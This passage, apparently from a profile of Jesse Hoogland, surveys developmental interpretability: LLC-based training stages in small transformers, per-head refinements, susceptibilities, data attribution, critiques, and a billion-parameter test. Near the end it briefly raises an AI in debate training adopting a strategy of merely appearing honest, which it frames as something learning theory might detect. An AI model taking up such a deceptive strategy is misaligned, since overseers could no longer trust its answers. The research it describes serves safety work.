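In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Hoogland and Wang are joint first authors, and the paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Murfet had the idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages and coordinated the project. Wang led the experiments on a small language model, and Hoogland led those on an even smaller network that solves regression problems.

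Both experiments track the LLC, which measures how complex a model is near its current weights. The team couldn't calculate it exactly, so they estimated it with a sampling algorithm that starts from a saved copy of the network and changes the weights in small random steps. The steps favour low loss, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by a factor that acts as an inverse temperature. In a bowl-shaped landscape, every direction adds one half to the estimate, for the same reason that a spring stores an average energy of half the temperature, in suitable units. Flatter directions add less. The team plotted the estimates against training time and drew a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off.

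The language model had about 3 million weights and two layers, each with eight attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Researchers used the LLC curve to divide its training into five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
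| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "fet" followed "Mur" once and "Mur" comes up again, the head makes "fet" more likely. It relies on previous-token heads in the first layer, which record what came just before each position. Together they form a circuit with which the model begins to learn in context, meaning its predictions improve as it reads more of a text. Researchers at Anthropic had already described the circuit in networks of the same design, so Hoogland's team knew what to look for.

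The regression model had about 50,000 weights. It had to predict the output for a new input from example pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and answer zero, which is the best guess without them. By step 40,000 it could infer the rule from the examples. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while many of the weights in its last normalisation layer shrank to zero.

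The method found the boundaries without prior knowledge of what the networks were learning. Training runs with different random starting points gave similar divisions, and in the regression model, standard measures of curvature didn't show the boundaries clearly. But the team then had to search each stage for something that had changed, and such a search will often find something in a long stretch of training. The paper's title says that degeneracy, the freedom to change weights without changing the loss, "drives" development, but in the discussion Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish a causal connection.

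The LLC also fell during LM3 and during the last two stages in which the team saw the regression model change. In a simple Bayesian phase transition, the LLC should rise because the extra data justify a more complex solution. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but the team left a full explanation as an open problem. They suspect the LLC fell in the regression model because some weights shrank to zero, so changes to many other weights no longer affected the output.

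### Single heads and single kinds of text

The LLC of a whole network doesn't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues refined the measure. They froze all the weights except those of one attention head to measure that head's complexity alone, and they replaced the training data with a particular kind of text, such as computer code. Hoogland is an equal first author with Wang and van Wingerden.

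They applied this to the same two-layer language model. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. Automatically clustering the curves by shape produced groups that matched a classification of the heads by function. Some heads attend to the previous token, some to the current one, and some do induction. The rest mostly memorise "multigrams", common groups of tokens that may have other tokens between them. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had memorised more multigrams, while those with a lower LLC followed simple rules. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a component.

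The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. The team predicted from this geometric difference that the head had specialised in patterns common in code. They confirmed this by switching off each head in turn to see which of the network's predictions worsened most. For this head, they were mostly predictions involving punctuation and syntax.

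It also helped them find a new circuit. They measured each head's complexity on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. From LM3 onwards, this measure fell for the first layer's multigram heads but at first kept rising in the second layer, which suggested that the information was moving. Hoogland told Filan that the team could confirm in a handful of cases that a multigram had moved between layers. The first-layer heads had begun to work with the second layer on harder patterns, such as closing a quotation mark before the parenthesis around it. He said this multigram circuit was as fundamental as the induction circuit, but that the team still didn't fully understand the model.

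Much of the evidence for the circuit came from switching off heads and the connections between them. Hoogland thought other techniques could also have sorted the heads into types. Wang and colleagues couldn't guarantee that their LLC values were accurate, because nobody knows the true values for transformers. They were more confident that a head with a higher estimate is more complex than one with a lower estimate.

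### Nudging the data

In 2025 the group adapted a method that physicists use to study materials. A metal's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetization changes in a weak field, and it reveals something about the metal's internal structure. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a small change in the data, such as a slightly larger share of code, as the field and measure how an attention head responds. Garrett Baker and Wang are joint first authors, followed by Hoogland and Murfet. Vinayak Pathak joined them for the version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

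Researchers can calculate a head's susceptibility without retraining the network. They vary the head's weights at random and record the loss on all the data and the loss on a single token. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two losses, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If changes that damage the head overall also make the token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and the head was probably helping to predict that token. If the same changes make the token more likely, the head was suppressing it.

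Baker and colleagues did this for every head of the 3-million-weight model and for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. The main pattern was the same for all heads and had to do with where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. In each of four independently trained networks, the next pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from all the others.

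That is a good result for a method that is given no information about circuits. But the pattern accounts for under 2% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the team recognised it because they already knew which heads to expect. A harder test would be to find an unknown circuit in a larger model. Baker and colleagues say that their main limitation is the quality of the sampling algorithm, and that the main obstacle to using larger models is that each component needs separate samples.

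Hoogland did not co-write all the work that followed from this. Wang and Murfet wrote "Patterning", from January 2026, and also co-wrote "Towards Spectroscopy" with four others. "Towards Spectroscopy" looks for clusters in the susceptibilities of language models.

He is the last of four authors, usually the place of the senior researcher, on Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. Data attribution asks how a model's loss on one example would change if another example counted for slightly more in training. The usual methods treat this influence as fixed. If training goes through stages, it should vary, and the team worked out how. Suppose a model is passing from an old solution to a new one, which has probability p. The transition then adds a term to the influence of one example on another, with a size proportional to

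p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two solutions in the loss on each example. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 0.1 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so the term peaks halfway through the transition. It is largest for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the product is negative, and giving more weight to the first harms the second.

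The team tested this on a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows in the first stage, when it needed to know that both are animals, but did harm in the second, when it had to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the example gave a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues also removed examples for short periods, and the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the predicted peak. They report sudden changes of influence in language models too, at the known stages.

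In 2023, Hoogland described the hope that a small intervention at the right moment of training could determine how a model turns out. Of his published work, the experiment with short removals comes closest to achieving this. It shows that timing matters in a very simple network, but it doesn't show that developers could use timing to prevent a harmful trait in a large one.

### Whether these are phase transitions

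One reader of Timaeus's launch announcement asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in the training of networks larger than toy models. Loss curves are often S-shaped, with a plateau, a steep drop and another plateau. The reader suspected that induction heads produce such curves because several parts of the network are useful only in combination, so each learns faster as the others improve. This simpler explanation does not require a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which is a jump between two minima of an energy.

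The Timaeus team answered that the S-shaped drop and the Bayesian transition differ, and that the link between them isn't obvious. In their account, a network in training is influenced first by one level point in the loss landscape and then by another. For large enough datasets, the only real requirement for a matching Bayesian transition is that the LLC be higher at the second point, which researchers can check by estimating it. Murfet and other colleagues had done so for the small superposition networks. The team said nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, but that it was reasonable to be confident they exist.

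By that test, the 2024 results count partly against the hypothesis, because the condition fails where the LLC falls from one plateau to the next, as in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues wrote about "developmental stages" in that work and expected changes in larger models to be more gradual. The results support a weaker claim than the founding one, namely that training has recognisable stages, some of which may correspond to Bayesian transitions.

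A deeper objection to using a Bayesian theory for networks trained by gradient descent is that the geometry around a solution, which the LLC measures, may not reveal how likely training is to reach it. *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, a forum post, illustrates this with two craters in a plane. Their floors can be identical, but if a valley leads down into one, far more water will drain into it. Like the water, gradient descent moves downhill in small steps, so it finds structures it can build piece by piece, with each piece lowering the loss. It will rarely find an equally simple structure whose parts are useless until all are in place.

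Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a mathematician who works with Timaeus, replied that the post was broadly compatible with developmental interpretability. He didn't think anyone had equated gradient descent with Bayesian learning outside toy models, at least not for a long time. He still expected the geometry of the loss landscape to control which structures form, with the LLC as the most important measure of it but not the only one. He thereby conceded that comparing the free energies of two solutions isn't enough to predict which one training will reach. The group is therefore betting that some measure of the geometry will predict this better.

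Barez, Wu and colleagues also criticise the programme on prediction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their November 2026 survey of interpretability research. They call the match between changes in the LLC and known events in training the central empirical result of developmental interpretability. But researchers have made these matches only after training had finished, and nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition. This gap is serious because the programme set out to warn developers when a dangerous capability is forming.

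Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of nearly all research that looks for early warnings inside networks. But they also describe forecasts made by other means. In one case, researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That method doesn't explain what happens inside the network, but it provides some of the forecasting that Hoogland wanted from a theory.

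### A test with a billion weights

Also in November 2026, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested SLT's measurements on a much larger model, Pythia-1B (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*). Pythia-1B is an open language model with 154 saved versions from its training. The group gave it strings of nested brackets to complete and, by intervening on its 144 components, identified 26 that form a circuit for the task. They then tested whether the components that matter most are also those whose weights the task constrains most tightly, as one would expect if the geometry SLT measures reflects the model's computation.

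At the end of training, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, although the group hadn't identified the circuit on such text. During training, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's importance. But most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, since it was still 0.50 when the group compared each component's curvature with the importance of a typical component instead of its own.

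Ji and colleagues also report two problems with the LLC itself. Under standard settings, the sampling algorithm changed each weight by several times its typical size, and the model's predictions changed too, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. With a penalty strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the penalty. When they instead kept the samples within the region where predictions stay the same, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the entire estimate. The finer differences that set SLT apart from older measures, such as whether a valley is shaped like w² or w⁴, contributed well under 1%.

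These findings mean that researchers can't assume an LLC estimate from a large model measures what the theory defines. They don't overturn Hoogland's results on small models, which the group didn't retest and which his team had checked by switching off heads. The standard sampler's estimates also reflected something real about the model, because they tracked its growing ability to locate the last open bracket, which none of the local measures did.

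### The case for theory

Hoogland argues more broadly that AI will need some theory of learning, whether or not the present tools are good enough. He told Hsu that tinkerers began the industrial revolution without thermodynamics. They discovered a few simple ways to improve a steam engine, such as raising the pressure and widening the temperature difference between its hot and cold parts. To go further, engineers needed theory to design stronger materials and better fuels. He compared pressure and temperature to the amount of data and the length of training, which AI companies have found they can use to improve their systems. As new systems become more expensive, he argued, trial and error will get harder, and developers will need theory to decide where to search and which areas to avoid.

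Hsu pointed out that this is just as good an argument for making models more capable. Hoogland defended the value of understanding for safety but conceded that it might not be enough. He also told Hsu that AI systems might soon run thousands or millions of experiments in parallel, and that most alignment research may take place then. If they do, trial and error could remain effective for longer than it did with steam engines. Even if AI does need a theory, the analogy is no reason to think that theory will be SLT.

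He did describe one specific use for a theory of learning, which he credits to Geoffrey Irving. In a training method called debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim. Mathematicians might prove that the answer is honest when neither system can do better by changing its strategy. Real training would never quite reach that point, but researchers could use learning theory to estimate how far away a system is, and whether the remaining error looks like random noise or like a strategy of appearing honest. This could allow them to gain more confidence by using more computing power.

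Hoogland believes in SLT but is less sure that it will reach AI companies in time. Since 2023, researchers have extended its methods from toy networks to language models with 6.9 billion weights and a 9-billion-weight model that scores other models' answers, according to Ji and colleagues. His median forecast for when AI will take over AI research leaves researchers a little over four years to make the methods reliable at that size and apply them to the much larger systems the companies are building.
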